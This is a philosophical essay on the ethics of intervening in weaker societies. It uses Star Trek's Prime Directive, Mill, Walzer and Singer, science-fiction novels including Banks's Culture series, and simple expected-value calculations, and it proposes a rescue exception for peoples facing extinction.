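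A drawback of the ban is that it also stops captains whose confidence is justified. If some captains really are right 90% of the time, Starfleet loses 0.4 on average whenever it prevents one of them from acting. Suppose a share q of captains are this reliable and the rest are right 70% of the time. Without a ban, the average result is 0.4q − 0.8(1 − q), which is positive only if q is more than two thirds. So even if most captains are reliable, Starfleet could still do better with a flat ban if it can't tell which ones are. If it could tell, it would do better still by letting only those captains intervene.

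All of this depends on h being several times as large as b. If both are 1, the required p drops to one half and the same overconfident captains gain 0.4 on average, so the ban is harmful. Defenders of the ban can argue that damage to a whole society tends to be permanent, while many benefits, such as a new technology, would have arrived later anyway. That is plausible for interventions involving weapons or constitutions, but much less so for rescuing a people who will otherwise die out, since a failed rescue would leave them little worse off.

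A Starfleet captain also seems to have no way of learning her own p. Mooney finds it unsettling that nobody went back to check on Ornara after such a drastic decision. In "Trusted Sources", regular return visits are new, and Captain Carol Freeman has had to propose them herself, as "Project Swing By". Captains who never see the results of their decisions can't discover that their 90% is really 70%. This is a good reason both to keep a ban for now and to start making return visits.

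### Freedom as something a people must win

Even if the captains were good judges, they might still have to stay out. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a free country generally should not help another people overthrow their own rulers.

John Stuart Mill argues that people stay free only if they value freedom enough to defend it against anyone at home who tries to take it away. The one good test of this, he thinks, is whether enough of them to win are willing "to brave labour and danger for their liberation". The struggle also teaches them most of the habits that freedom requires, because people become attached to what they have made sacrifices for. If foreigners win the fight for them, they neither prove their commitment nor learn these habits. Their new institutions then last only until a general or a group of conspirators overthrows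 them or reduces them to empty forms.

Mill himself raises a strong objection. People can't learn the virtues of free citizens while they live under a tyrant, so perhaps somebody has to free them first. He replies that this would settle the question if intervention made them free, but that it rarely does, though he refuses to say it never does.

The weaker premise in Mill's argument is that a fight for freedom tests how much people want it. People who badly want to be free can still lose because the other side has more guns. Mill accepts this when the guns are foreign. He says the Hungarians were likely to win their war against Austria until Russia joined in, and that Britain would then have been right to help them, because it would only have been restoring a balance that Russia had upset. But a native ruler can have an overwhelming advantage too. Landru controls the minds of nearly everyone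 on his planet, so their failure to overthrow him doesn't show how much they would value freedom. Mill's general rule would still forbid Kirk to help them, even though the reason for the rule doesn't apply to their case.

Picard seems to apply Mill's argument to Ornara when he tells Crusher that the crisis will give both peoples a chance to advance in their own ways. But he never tells the Ornarans that they are addicts, and people can hardly prove their love of liberty in a struggle they don't know about. Mill was also less strict than Picard. He allowed a free country to give another people the moral support of its opinion, and telling the Ornarans what felicium does seems to fall well within that.

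### Mill's exception for "barbarians"

Mill limited his rule to "civilized peoples", such as those of Christian Europe, so it excluded the kind of society that the Prime Directive mainly protects. He wrote that barbarians "have no rights as a nation" except a right to treatment that will make them fit to become one as soon as possible. He still thought that ordinary morality protected individual barbarians as it protects anyone else.

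John Stuart Mill gave two main reasons for not extending the rule of non-intervention to "barbarians", in a passage that later circulated on its own as *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*. He argued that they would not follow the rules that a civilized nation followed toward them, and that they were still at a stage when foreign conquest was likely to do them good. He asked whether it would have been better if Gaul and Spain had never belonged to the Roman Empire.

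Mill and Starfleet both believe that some peoples are not ready to be treated as equals. Mill concludes that a people's low level of development removes its protection against interference, while Starfleet gives such peoples its strictest protection.

The best reply to Mill is his own argument that people learn to govern themselves by struggling to do so. If he is right, foreign rule is a poor way to prepare them. His point about reciprocity has some force for treaties, which need both sides to keep them, but an empire can choose not to conquer a people too weak to threaten it without any promise in return. His question about Gaul has no clear answer, because nobody can observe how Gaul would have developed if the Romans had left it alone.

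In *Liberal Quotidian Practices of World Ordering* (2013), the political theorist Kimberly Hutchings explains how Mill could hold both views. On her reading, he used "civilization" in two senses, to mean wealth and organization or the capacity to use freedom well. He thought a people needed wealth and organization to have this capacity, but could have them without it. Starfleet's officers reason in a similar way when they take warp drive, an engineering achievement, as a sign that a people is ready for contact. Hutchings also stresses that people who draw such a line assume they have the judgement to draw it. Starfleet assumes this too, although a people it misjudges is left without contact rather than put under a foreign governor.

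### Communities, governments and a criterion that nobody has supplied

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer revived Mill's argument in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), using its principles about intervention but leaving aside much of the rest of the essay. Critics objected that he was protecting states, including tyrannical ones, at the expense of the people inside them. In *The Moral Standing of States* (1980), Walzer replied that he was concerned with the political community beneath the state. Foreign armies have to stay out so that its members can work out their common life within the state. He argued that outsiders should presume that a government fits its people in some way, because they usually know too little about that people's history and loyalties to say that it doesn't.

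Charles Beitz, in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited*, identifies collective self-determination as the central value in Walzer's view. Mill's warning that imposed freedom collapses is a claim about outcomes, but for Walzer, self-determination matters even when a community chooses badly.

But "the community" rarely chooses as one, as Durken's secret refusal on Malcor III showed. Walzer does allow intervention to help peoples fighting to secede, in civil wars where another foreign power has already intervened, and against massacre and enslavement. Under ordinary oppression, he argues, citizens have a right to rebel, but foreigners may not exercise it for them. That is a good answer when rebellion is possible, but it doesn't help people under mind control, like Landru's. Walzer's theory would probably have to count mind control as enslavement, though, and so allow intervention.

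The political scientist Michael Doyle, in *A Few Words on Mill, Walzer, and Nonintervention* (2009), finds Mill's essay both attractive and alarming. He thinks the modern conscience tries to follow three contradictory principles: to help people regardless of borders, to respect national self-determination, and to accept that states must look after their own security in a world without a common authority. In his view, the case for intervention should extend beyond Walzer's three exceptions and can draw on Mill to do so. It still lacks convincing criteria for when an intervention is likely to do more good than harm.

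Doyle emphasizes how much the ethics of intervention depends on consequences, which brings part of the self-determination argument back to the inequality. Mill's warning that freedom won by foreigners won't last is a claim that p is low. A captain with a proven record of successful interventions could answer Mill, but her record wouldn't answer someone who thinks a good life is worth less to a people if a stranger arranged it.

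### Two novels about gods who hold back

The brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, Soviet science fiction writers, tested that view in *Hard to Be a God* (1964). Historians from a communist future Earth live in disguise in Arkanar, a medieval kingdom sliding into something like fascism. One of them, known there as Don Rumata, smuggles scholars to safety but may do little else. After rescuing a physician named Budakh, Rumata asks him what advice he would give a god, then answers each suggestion on the god's behalf.

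Budakh would have the god give everyone enough food, clothing and shelter. Rumata replies that the strong would take these things from the weak. If the god punished the cruel, the strongest of the weak would take their place and become cruel too. And if people received everything they needed and nobody could steal it, they would forget how to work and become domestic animals that the god would have to feed forever.

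These replies are quick predictions. A god who can hand out bread could presumably guard it, and he could stop before people became dependent. Budakh next suggests that the god make people love work and knowledge above everything else. Rumata knows that Earth could do this by hypnotizing the whole population, and he has no doubt that it would work, but he rejects it because it would replace these people with different ones. Here p is 1 and an objection remains, so this is a much cleaner test of self-determination than anything in "Symbiosis". It is also a narrow test, because an objection to rewriting people's desires does not rule out giving them bread, which would leave them the same people.

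Arata, a rebel leader in the novel, knows what Rumata is and asks him for weapons, but Rumata refuses. Arata complains that merely knowing him has done harm, because he used to fight every battle as though it were his last and now saves himself for the decisive ones, which he expects Rumata to join. Although Arata wants the help, his complaint makes Mill's point about the value of struggle. It suggests that the hope of rescue may weaken people even when no rescue comes, so a visitor known to be powerful can't avoid the problem just by doing nothing.

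In *Star Maker* (1937), the British writer Olaf Stapledon imagines an advanced civilization, the Symbiotics, that hides from younger worlds so that they don't lose their independence of mind. The Symbiotics reveal themselves only when a world has built a utopian society and begun to explore nearby planets. By then the news causes joy instead of despair, and the Symbiotics help the newcomers catch up and join them as equals. This threshold is better than warp drive because it depends on how people treat one another as well as what they can build.

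In Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker*, some worlds can't advance beyond a certain point, though their inhabitants are not wicked. They repeatedly build a civilization, wreck it in wars between nations and classes, and sink back into barbarism. The Symbiotics watch them by telepathy and never intervene. The narrator compares these worlds to wild animals in a national park, preserved out of scientific interest.

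Mill could not defend this, because struggle teaches only people who can learn from it. Walzer could say that the people on those worlds still have a common life of their own, however miserable. But none of them has chosen the endless repetition or knows that help exists. The Symbiotics also gain something from watching, so it is hard to tell whether they respect these people's independence or just want to observe them undisturbed.

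### Restraint of the strong

Powerful societies tend to mistake their own interest for other people's good, often sincerely, and at the time no one can reliably tell which cases are honest. If so, a rule that makes exceptions for good intentions will permit nearly every intervention. A flat ban at least removes the excuse. Varoufakis sees this as the great merit of the Prime Directive. People can argue forever about whether the United States invaded Afghanistan to save women from extremists or for strategic reasons, but under the directive the invader's motives make no difference.

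Self-interest is a worse problem than the overconfidence in the calculation above, because a self-interested captain may misjudge which results the planet would welcome as well as the odds of achieving them. A better estimate of p would correct only the error about the odds.

Mill may be an example. He had worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India until 1858, and a year later he published a theory of non-intervention that exempted rule over "barbarians". This doesn't prove that his job shaped his theory, but it shows that readers can learn little about such a theory from its author's sincerity. Hutchings describes a similar pattern in Afghanistan, where Western governments explained both the invasion and the later withdrawal by what the Afghans had failed to become. Interveners who blame the failure on the people they came to help will not learn much from it.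 Walzer (2007), in *Mill's “A few words on non-intervention”*, notes that both right and left have been ready to send troops abroad when the local circumstances suited them.

One objection is that staying out can be selfish too. Mill wrote that refraining from intervention is sometimes as hard to justify as intervening, and a fleet that keeps its medicines to itself spares itself trouble. The reply has to be that conquerors have done more damage than people who stayed at home. That seems right about empires, but it is a claim about results, so this argument depends partly on what intervention actually does.

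In *Star Trek: A humanist communist manifesto for our times* (2025), Varoufakis argues that a society driven by accumulation inevitably expands. The Federation could adopt the Prime Directive only because it had already abolished scarcity, with machines called replicators that turn energy into almost any object. This argument leads to another objection, though Varoufakis doesn't intend it. If he is right, the societies that most need the rule will never adopt it, leaving it to the Federation, which has the least need of it.

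But people can want things other than money. Gill tried out his theory of efficient government on a planet. Freeman takes a journalist along on the first Project Swing By mission, so her reputation is at stake when she offers Ornara help that it doesn't want. Banks's Culture has abolished scarcity as thoroughly as the Federation has, but its citizens still need Contact's good works to feel useful. So the rule still has some purpose in a society without scarcity, though the interests it restrains there are milder than those behind most real empires.

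### Was the Prime Directive about Vietnam?

Varoufakis also says there can be little doubt that the directive was "an intentional critique of US foreign policy". He says its creators devised it in 1966, while President Lyndon Johnson was sending another 100,000 troops to Vietnam, and notes that NBC broadcast "The Return of the Archons" only hours after American aircraft had bombed Haiphong harbour.

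He relies on dates and plots, and cites no memo, draft or interview in which a writer confirms his claim. The timing of the raid can't support his claim, because the episode was already finished. The plot also fits badly, since Kirk sets the directive aside, brings down a foreign government and leaves advisers behind. In 1967 a supporter of the war could have enjoyed that as much as an opponent.

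In *Star Trek in the Vietnam Era* (1994), the cultural historian H. Bruce Franklin traces the series' changing view of the war through four episodes. In his reading, "The City on the Edge of Forever" (April 1967) and "A Private Little War" (February 1968) treat the war as an unpleasant necessity, while "The Omega Glory" (March 1968) and "Let That Be Your Last Battlefield" (January 1969) turn against it, as much of the country did after the communists' Tet offensive in early 1968. If Franklin is right about the earlier pair, the series was not yet protesting against the war when it introduced the Prime Directive.

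Franklin's sequence is also weak evidence that the people who made the show changed their minds. Four episodes out of 79 are a small sample, and broadcast order is a poor guide to what the writers were thinking. Gene Roddenberry had drafted "The Omega Glory" by 1965, as a possible second pilot, so its message can't have begun as a response to Tet. Franklin may well be right about what these stories meant to people who watched them in 1968.

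Star Trek's writers had Vietnam in mind at least once. In "A Private Little War", Kirk cites the "brush wars" of twentieth-century Asia to explain why he is about to supply one side with guns.

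## Rescue: whether a people may be left to die

The arguments for leaving weaker societies alone mostly assume that those societies will survive. A people that wins its own freedom needs a future in which to use it, and a captain who stays away now can visit later only if someone is still alive. A planet about to break apart is therefore the hardest case for the Prime Directive.

### Disasters and disease

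In "Pen Pals" (1989), the android officer Data picks up a faint radio signal in which a girl asks whether anybody is out there, and he answers yes. The girl, Sarjenka, lives on Drema IV, where nobody knows about other inhabited worlds. Data talks to her for eight weeks before he tells Picard, and by then he has realized that her planet is suffering the same upheavals that destroyed its neighbours. Picard orders him to end contact, and the senior officers debate whether to let the Dremans die. Keith DeCandido, reviewing the episode for Tor.com, thought this was possibly the best discussion of the directive in the series.

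Memory Alpha's *Pen Pals (episode)* quotes much of the debate. Worf, a Klingon officer, calls the directive an absolute. Katherine Pulaski, the ship's doctor, finds such rigidity callous and "even a little cowardly". Picard sides with Worf until Data plays a transmission in which a frightened Sarjenka begs for help. Picard says that her whisper from the dark has become a plea and that the crew can't turn its back. The crew then uses modified probes to break up the crystal formations that are tearing the planet apart. Data has meanwhile brought Sarjenka aboard to save her life, so Picard has Pulaski erase her memory of the ship.

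The plea changed less than Picard supposed, because the Dremans were in just as much danger before he heard it. A request is evidence that people would welcome help, and a host of Women at Warp likes the idea that answering one shows respect for their judgement. But a child can't consent for a planet, and Picard heard this child only because she had a transmitter and Data was improving the ship's sensors. Picard was also stricter than his officers about what counted as a request. According to Trek.fm, he called it "sophistry" to treat her original signal as one. By that standard, a people without radios could never qualify, and section 1 forbids anyone to tell them there is somebody to ask. It makes more sense to presume that people want to survive an earthquake unless they say otherwise.

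Erasing Sarjenka's memory was a separate decision that the rescue didn't require. One child's story about a friend in the sky would hardly have changed her civilization, and Mark Watches calls the erasure a nonconsensual medical procedure.

Picard holds firm for longer in "Homeward" (1994). The atmosphere of Boraal II will be gone in 38 hours, and Nikolai Rozhenko, a Federation observer and Worf's foster brother, wants to shelter one village. Picard refuses and, according to Memory Alpha, won't let Nikolai return to the surface, but offers him the ship's computer to save his research logs. The crew watches from the bridge as the planet dies, and Picard speaks of honouring the lives "which we cannot save". The Enterprise could have saved some of them, however. Nikolai has secretly moved the sleeping villagers to the holodeck, a room that can simulate any surroundings, and they think they are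 still on Boraal. Picard then reluctantly agrees to take them to a new planet.

Fans sometimes say that Starfleet had by this time let sixty peoples die out, but they usually cite no dialogue to support the figure, so it deserves little trust. Picard's remark that this is "one of those times" when the crew must face the directive's consequences does imply that there had been others.

Picard's most serious objection to Nikolai's plan is that nobody on the ship has the right to choose which Boraalans live. Nikolai was partial, since a woman in the village was carrying his child. But letting everybody die would not have helped the people he left out, and a captain who cared about fairness could have drawn lots among the villages.

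Vorin, who keeps the village's chronicle, finds his way out of the holodeck and discovers the deception. Crusher can't erase his memory, and Vorin kills himself because he can't live with what he knows. His death is a strong argument against rescuing people by deceiving them, but a much weaker one against rescuing them at all, since without the rescue he would have died on Boraal with everyone else. Nikolai, who deceived the villagers, stays with them as their new chronicler.

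"Dear Doctor" (2002), an episode of the prequel series *Enterprise*, involves a slower death. The Valakians, who have spaceships but no warp drive, ask Archer for help against an illness that killed more than 12 million of them the year before. Phlox, the ship's doctor, finds that the cause is genetic and predicts that they will be extinct in less than two centuries. He also finds a cure. But the Menk, a second intelligent species on the planet, are immune, and Phlox believes they are on the verge of an evolutionary awakening that a cure would hold back. He persuades Archer to withhold it. Archer leaves a medicine that will ease the symptoms for about a decade, but he refuses to share warp drive, which the Valakians might have used to look for help elsewhere. In the original ending, Archer disagreed with Phlox and wanted to save them, but the network asked for a change.

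Phlox is wrong about evolution. Natural selection explains which organisms leave descendants, but it doesn't entitle one species to take another's place. His case would be stronger if it rested on justice to the Menk, whom the Valakians have underestimated and held back. Even so, a cure would leave the Menk no worse off than they were, and Archer could have offered it while pressing the Valakians to treat them better. Nobody asked the Menk whether they wanted the Valakians to die. The 2022 text of the directive would probably even permit the cure, because the Valakians already know about other worlds and so fall under section 2, which forbids only interference with social development.

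At the start of *Star Trek Into Darkness* (2013), Kirk's crew secretly tries to stop a volcano from wiping out the people of the planet Nibiru. Spock is trapped inside the volcano, and Kirk can save him only by flying the Enterprise into view. Kirk later loses his command for doing so. Spock argues afterwards that if all had gone to plan, the Nibirans would never have known of the interference. Admiral Pike calls that a technicality. Pike is right that a secret rescue changes a planet's history as much as an open one, but Spock's plan would have changed little beyond whether the Nibirans survived.

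### Fate, ignorance and the missing stopping point

During the debate in "Pen Pals", Riker asks whether it isn't arrogant to interfere if there is a cosmic plan. Troi answers that the Enterprise may be part of the plan. Stemwedel similarly says on Women at Warp that if fate is strong enough, what is supposed to happen will happen whatever anybody does. In that case, no rule is needed to protect it. But if people can upset the plan, a captain has to know what it is before she can tell whether a rescue would upset it or carry it out, and Riker doesn't claim to know. His reasoning would also forbid Pulaski to treat a wounded member of the crew.

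Picard is more worried that what the crew does today may profoundly affect the future. A defence of his position quoted in a MetaFilter thread on "Homeward" describes the inability to see long-term consequences as the really scary part of playing god. But nobody can see the long-term consequences of leaving, either, so uncertainty is a good reason for restraint only when there is some particular harm to fear. The Dremans' descendants might start a terrible war in a thousand years, or they might prevent one. Unless Picard has some reason to expect the war, the two possibilities roughly cancel out, leaving the near certainty that the Dremans will die if he goes. In the *Voyager* episode "Time and Again", Janeway makes much the same argument about not knowing the future, and her pilot, Tom Paris, replies that anything must be better than an explosion that destroys the world.

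Picard also argues that once rescue begins, it has no stopping point. Green (2008) traces his examples in *Pen Pals* from geological disasters to wars and oppressive governments. If the crew may save millions from an earthquake, may it also save them from an epidemic, a war, or a government that enslaves them?

This argument is logically weak. No exact number of deaths separates a disaster from an extinction, but Drema IV clearly faces extinction. Picard reasons the other way in the film *Star Trek: Insurrection* (1998), when the Federation wants to move six hundred people off their planet without their consent. He asks how many people it takes before this becomes wrong, and concludes from the lack of an answer that he should protect even six hundred. Earthquakes also differ in kind from governments. Nobody on Drema IV wants the earthquakes, so the crew can stop them without overruling anyone.

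The argument is stronger as a claim about captains. A captain who badly wants to remove a dictator will be tempted to describe the dictator's subjects as doomed, and once a fleet has excused a few such cases, the next captain can cite them as precedents. These risks justify defining the exception narrowly and having someone else check the captain's evidence, but they don't justify letting the Dremans die.

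### Nobody left to decide

Self-determination can't be a reason to let a whole society die, because its people must be alive to make their own decisions. Mill's claim that people learn the habits of freedom by struggling for it isn't a reason either, because if an earthquake kills everyone, nobody is left to learn those habits.

A defender could reply that respecting a choice sometimes matters more than survival. Doctors accept a competent patient's refusal of treatment even when the patient will die without it. But they also treat an unconscious patient who has refused nothing, and a people unaware that help exists is much more like the unconscious patient. If some Dremans learned of the offer and preferred to die with their world, Picard should leave them alone, but they couldn't refuse on behalf of their neighbours or their neighbours' children.

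The argument from bad results fails here too. In the earlier test for intervening, p > h/(b + h), the harm of a failed attempt, h, is close to zero for a doomed people, because failure takes only what they were about to lose. Suppose saving them does 100 units of good, and a failed attempt does 1 unit of harm by adding fear and confusion to their last days. The required chance of success is then 1/101, or just under 1%. Overconfidence, which was a strong reason for a flat ban, hardly matters here. A captain who thinks she has a 30% chance when she has only 10% still does good on average, because 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1 = 9.1.

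All this assumes that the people are doomed. If they would have survived, a failed intervention might ruin a society that was in no danger. Suppose that a plan has a 30% chance of working, and that for a people who were never in danger, success gains nothing and failure costs 100 units. The attempt is worth about 19 units on average if the captain's diagnosis is 90% likely to be right, but about −20 if it is only 50% likely. So a captain should spend her effort on confirming the danger, as the survey team in "Pen Pals" did, and worry less about whether the remedy is certain to work.

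Harm to third parties can also raise h. A crew might save one planet by deflecting an asteroid toward another, or settle refugees on land that somebody else needs. Survival might also be worse than death, for instance if the only available rescuer intended to enslave the survivors. The survivors are usually the best judges of that, but they can judge only if someone has saved them. Vorin was able to decide that he couldn't go on, a choice the Boraalans outside his village never had.

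### Letting die and the child in the pond

Jammer's Reviews, a *Star Trek* review site, objects that abandoning the villagers in "Homeward" would have had the "same net effect" as killing them. Many philosophers would answer that doing harm is worse than allowing it, even when the effects are the same. Philippa Foot defended a distinction of this kind in the 1967 paper that contains her runaway tram example. She wrote that most people let others starve in distant countries, and that there is surely something wrong with them for doing so, but that sending poisoned food would be a different matter.

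This distinction might partly excuse a captain who flies past a dying planet, but it can't justify forbidding her to stop. Even if letting people die is less bad than killing them, it doesn't follow that saving them is wrong, and section 1 restrains crews who are willing and able to help. Picard also does more than let the Boraalans die when he prevents Nikolai from going back to them, just as a bystander who holds back a swimmer trying to reach a drowning child does more than let the child drown.

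The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made the example of the drowning child famous in his essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972). A passerby who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even though it will muddy their clothes. Singer thinks this follows from a general principle that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Neither distance nor the presence of others who could help makes a difference. He also offers a weaker version, on which people have to act only if they would sacrifice nothing morally significant.

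Even the weaker version seems to require the rescue in "Pen Pals", which uses some probes and some crew time. A defender of the directive could say that Picard would be sacrificing the rule itself, because each breach makes the next one easier. That would be a real loss, but Starfleet could avoid most of it by writing the exception into the rule, so that a captain who saves a planet isn't breaking it.

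Critics of Singer usually say he asks too much. A fleet that followed his stronger principle might have to give up exploring and search for dying worlds full time. But Starfleet could accept a smaller duty to help the peoples its ships come across, as most of those critics would accept a duty to save a child in front of them. The Enterprise had already found Drema IV and Boraal II, so helping their peoples required no search. Singer and his critics disagree about how much a rescuer must give up, but they would probably agree that there is a duty to help when a rescue required so little.

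### A society's own war

In Judith and Garfield Reeves-Stevens's novel *Prime Directive* (1990), Federation observers on a moon watch two states on the planet Talin IV drift toward nuclear war. Disabling the missiles might save everybody, but it might also panic one government into firing first or hand victory to the side with the larger army. Disaster is also less certain than in an earthquake, because governments sometimes step back at the last moment, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over Cuba in 1962. A captain who intervened too early could therefore start a war that the two states would have avoided.

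In "Too Short a Season", a 1988 episode of *The Next Generation*, a Starfleet admiral admits that he once armed two factions on a planet equally, hoping for a stalemate. They fought for forty years. Most wars leave a society behind, so the arguments for letting its members settle their own quarrels still largely apply. A rescue exception should therefore allow outsiders to stop the use of weapons that would kill nearly everybody, but not to decide who should win.

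### When the visitors set off the harm

In *Prodigy*, the Federation's arrival causes a war. The show's first villain, the Diviner, comes from a future in which a Federation ship makes contact with his people, the Vau N'Akat. Some of them want to join the Federation, others refuse, and the dispute becomes a civil war. The Federation declines to take sides, and the war destroys the Vau N'Akat. The Diviner regards all of this as a subtle act of aggression and travels back in time to destroy the Federation before it can reach his planet.

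He is wrong about the motive, since nothing suggests that the Federation wanted the war. But the Federation can't claim that it merely allowed the harm, because the Vau N'Akat are much worse off than if the visitors had never come. Stemwedel's principle that people bear some responsibility for the unintended harm they set in motion applies here. The Vau N'Akat chose to fight one another, which reduces the Federation's blame but doesn't remove it.

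The Federation's neutrality was also odd, because the two sides were fighting about the Federation. Backing the side that wanted to join would have looked like conquest. But the Federation could have withdrawn the invitation, offered to mediate or taken in refugees without choosing a winner. The version of the directive on the film prop allows a crew to correct an earlier violation or an accidental contamination, but this contact was deliberate and apparently lawful, so the exception wouldn't have applied.

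When the same war threatens in the altered history, Janeway starts modestly, pointing out that nothing prevents her from giving political asylum to Ilthuran, the younger version of the Diviner and the best hope for a peaceful settlement. Later she joins the fighting, and the war ends well. That outcome doesn't show how risky it was to join in. Offering asylum, however, was sensible regardless of the outcome, because visitors who have helped cause a war owe its victims at least a means of escape.

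### Dvorsky's attack and the limits of rescue

In his IEET article, Dvorsky builds his attack on the directive around "Dear Doctor". He calls the directive a disturbing application of social Darwinism because it treats societies that fail to develop by their own efforts as though they didn't deserve to survive. He argues that favouring one intelligent species over another for its genes makes no ethical sense, and that Phlox violated his duty to his patients. More generally, Dvorsky thinks that people often cause the most harm through inaction, and he asks who will play God if humans don't.

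He is right about the Valakians, and his argument applies even more clearly to the Dremans. But he wants the Federation to go much further than rescue and help less advanced civilizations develop and join it, a policy called uplift. If its efforts make things worse, he thinks it should refine its methods and try again. A defender of the directive can accept everything he says about extinction and still reject uplift. A failed rescue leaves a doomed people almost no worse off, whereas uplift puts at risk a society that would otherwise have carried on. The people harmed by the first attempt don't benefit when the Federation does better on another planet. And if the visitors don't act, in most cases the people who live there will.

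Women at Warp comes close to a workable test when Stemwedel asks whether a crew has a way to intervene that is likely to work and won't cause some comparable evil. For a people facing extinction, "likely" is too strict, since even a small chance is worth taking. Her condition about comparable evil should stay. Secrecy should give way when it endangers the survivors, as it did with the Halem'nites' disguised rain tower. A rescue exception added to section 1 as clause (e) might read:

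- A crew shall try to save a society when strong evidence shows that nearly all its members will die and that they cannot prevent this themselves in the time they have.
- An officer who did not propose the rescue shall check that evidence, unless the delay would make rescue impossible.
- The crew shall not attempt a rescue that it expects to cause comparable harm to others, or to leave the survivors in a condition that they would think worse than death.
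- Where the crew can ask the people in danger, it shall do so and respect the refusal of anyone who declines for themselves. It shall not treat silence as refusal.
- The crew shall use the effective method that changes the society least. In a war, it may disable weapons that threaten nearly everyone and shelter those who flee, but it shall not choose who governs.
- If the survivors will depend on anything the crew leaves behind, the crew shall teach them to maintain it, even if this means telling them about other worlds.
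- If the Federation's own actions helped to cause the danger, it shall offer mediation and refuge even when only part of the society is likely to die.

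## Contact and Special Circumstances: intervention justified by prediction

Iain M. Banks invented the Culture as an employer for Cheradenine Zakalwe, the hero of *Use of Weapons*, which he was planning in the 1970s. Zakalwe is extraordinarily good at war, and Banks wanted him to fight for decent people. The employer had to be "on the side of the angels" and still willing to hire him for dirty but justified work. Banks explained this in 2010 in emails to Roberts (2014), who later published the exchange in *Strange Horizons*. He added that the justification was always partly statistical, since the Culture "had to be able to prove" that its interference did good on the whole, even where nobody had invited it.

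If the Culture can do this, it has an answer to the best argument for a flat ban, which is that captains overrate their own judgement and seldom find out how their decisions turned out. Contact has Minds that forecast far better than any captain, and it keeps track of the results. Banks never set out the whole argument in one place, but it needs something like these four premises:

1. Contact can predict what will happen to a society if it interferes and if it doesn't.
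2. On those predictions, interfering does much more good than harm.
3. The people affected need not have agreed to it.
4. Contact has no selfish interest in the result.

If all four premises are true, Contact may interfere, and it may do so in secret when secrecy works best. The third premise is a moral claim, so no statistics could establish it. The fourth isn't strictly necessary, because a selfish helper can still help. But the weaker society can't check a Mind's forecasts, so it has to decide whether to trust them, and it has more reason to trust a forecaster who gains nothing.

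### A civil war on Chel

In *Look to Windward* (2000), Contact's prediction fails. The Chelgrians have lived under a strict caste system for thousands of years. The Culture secretly manipulates their politics until a member of a low caste wins high office and begins to reform the system. But once the lower castes control the army, they start a war of revenge against the higher ones. The war ends only after the Culture admits its interference.

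Accounts of the death toll differ. *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), a review on the science fiction blog Wrong Questions, gives five billion, while the podcast Classic SF with Andy Johnson gives four and a half billion in about 50 days. Banks said the war kills "millions", in remarks quoted on his official website under the heading *LOOK TO WINDWARD was published in 2000*.

He must have been speaking loosely, because the plot requires billions of deaths. The Chelgrians have a real heaven, run by some of their own people who have left the material universe. These guardians won't admit the war dead until an equal number of the Culture's citizens have died, so a group of high-caste Chelgrians sends Quilan, a soldier whose wife died in the war, to destroy the Mind that runs the Orbital Masaq'. They expect this to kill about a tenth of the inhabitants. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous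 Utopia of Iain M. Banks* explains that an Orbital can hold tens of billions of people, so a tenth would be billions.

The Culture excuses the failure by pointing out that the Chelgrians evolved from predators and, unusually for such an advanced people, still have castes. Banks thinks this is "not good enough". Patrick Thaddeus Jackson, who has taught the novel, argues on the blog Duck of Minerva that the Culture didn't pay enough attention to religion and other things it considers irrational. Huyler, a dead Chelgrian officer whose mind travels inside Quilan's head, thinks the Culture has become so used to success that it now tries to change each society with as few ships and resources as possible, for the sake of elegance. Banks largely agrees with him.

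If Huyler is right, Contact's good record helped to cause the disaster. Contact had presumably earned that record with plans that left something in reserve, and was then encouraged by it to try plans that left very little. The old success rate didn't apply to these new plans. Wrong Questions finds the scheme on Chel childishly heavy-handed, since it tried to undo an ancient hierarchy by changing one person at the top. That fits Huyler's theory, because a scheme with only one step takes few resources but leaves no fallback if that step fails.

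The Chelgrians also learned little from the war. Ziller, a Chelgrian composer who went into exile because he hated the caste system, points out that his people can now blame the Culture instead of examining themselves. Mill would have predicted something like this. The high-caste conspirators still believe that nature intended their castes, and they can now cite the war's five billion deaths against anyone who suggests reform.

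### What an average can show

Roberts asked Banks whether Chel showed that the statistical approach was fundamentally flawed, and Banks said it didn't. He said that nobody gets it right every time, even with very good statistics and the best intentions, but the Culture admits its mistake and adds the lesson to its statistics, which makes later interventions more cautious. The sociologist Werner Binder, in *A Liberal Order Beyond Earth?* (2020), sees this in the last of the novels, *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), where the Culture interferes more carefully than before.

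Banks is right that one failure doesn't refute an average, but rare disasters make an average hard to establish. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a typical success does as much good as saving 10 million lives and that a disaster like Chel kills 5 billion people. By the earlier test, p > h/(b + h), Contact's chance of success has to exceed 5,000/5,010, or about 99.8%. That means fewer than one in every 501 interventions can end in such a disaster.

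If Contact had intervened 1,000 times with one disaster, its record would look excellent, with a net gain of almost 5 billion lives (999 × 10 million − 5 billion). But the true risk might be 1 in 400, which would make intervention harmful on average and still give Contact a 29% chance of at most one disaster in 1,000 attempts. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 501, Contact would need about 2,400 interventions with only one disaster among them. The Culture is nine thousand years old and may have that many. Those interventions would also have to resemble the next case, and the Culture excuses what happened on Chel by saying that the Chelgrians were unusual.

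Contact couldn't answer Quilan's complaint even with a sound average. The people who gained from its successes live on other planets, and none of them compensated him for the loss of his wife. A government that vaccinates children faces a similar complaint from the parents of the rare child injured by a vaccine, but it can reply that the vaccine was a good bet for that child too. Contact could say the same to low-caste Chelgrians, who stood to gain from the reforms, if it had an honest forecast for Chel in particular. It couldn't say this to the high castes, who would have lost their privileges even if everything had gone well. It could only make the argument about justice, which doesn't depend on statistics, that they had no right to those privileges.

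Banks also doesn't say to whom the Culture must prove its case. Contact chooses where to interfere, decides what counts as success and keeps the records. Binder quotes a line from a later novel, *Surface Detail* (2010), describing informed public opinion as the Culture's highest court, but that public consists of the Culture's own citizens, who need Contact's good works to feel useful. Huyler tells Quilan that even after Chel he hasn't heard any citizen suggest closing Contact.

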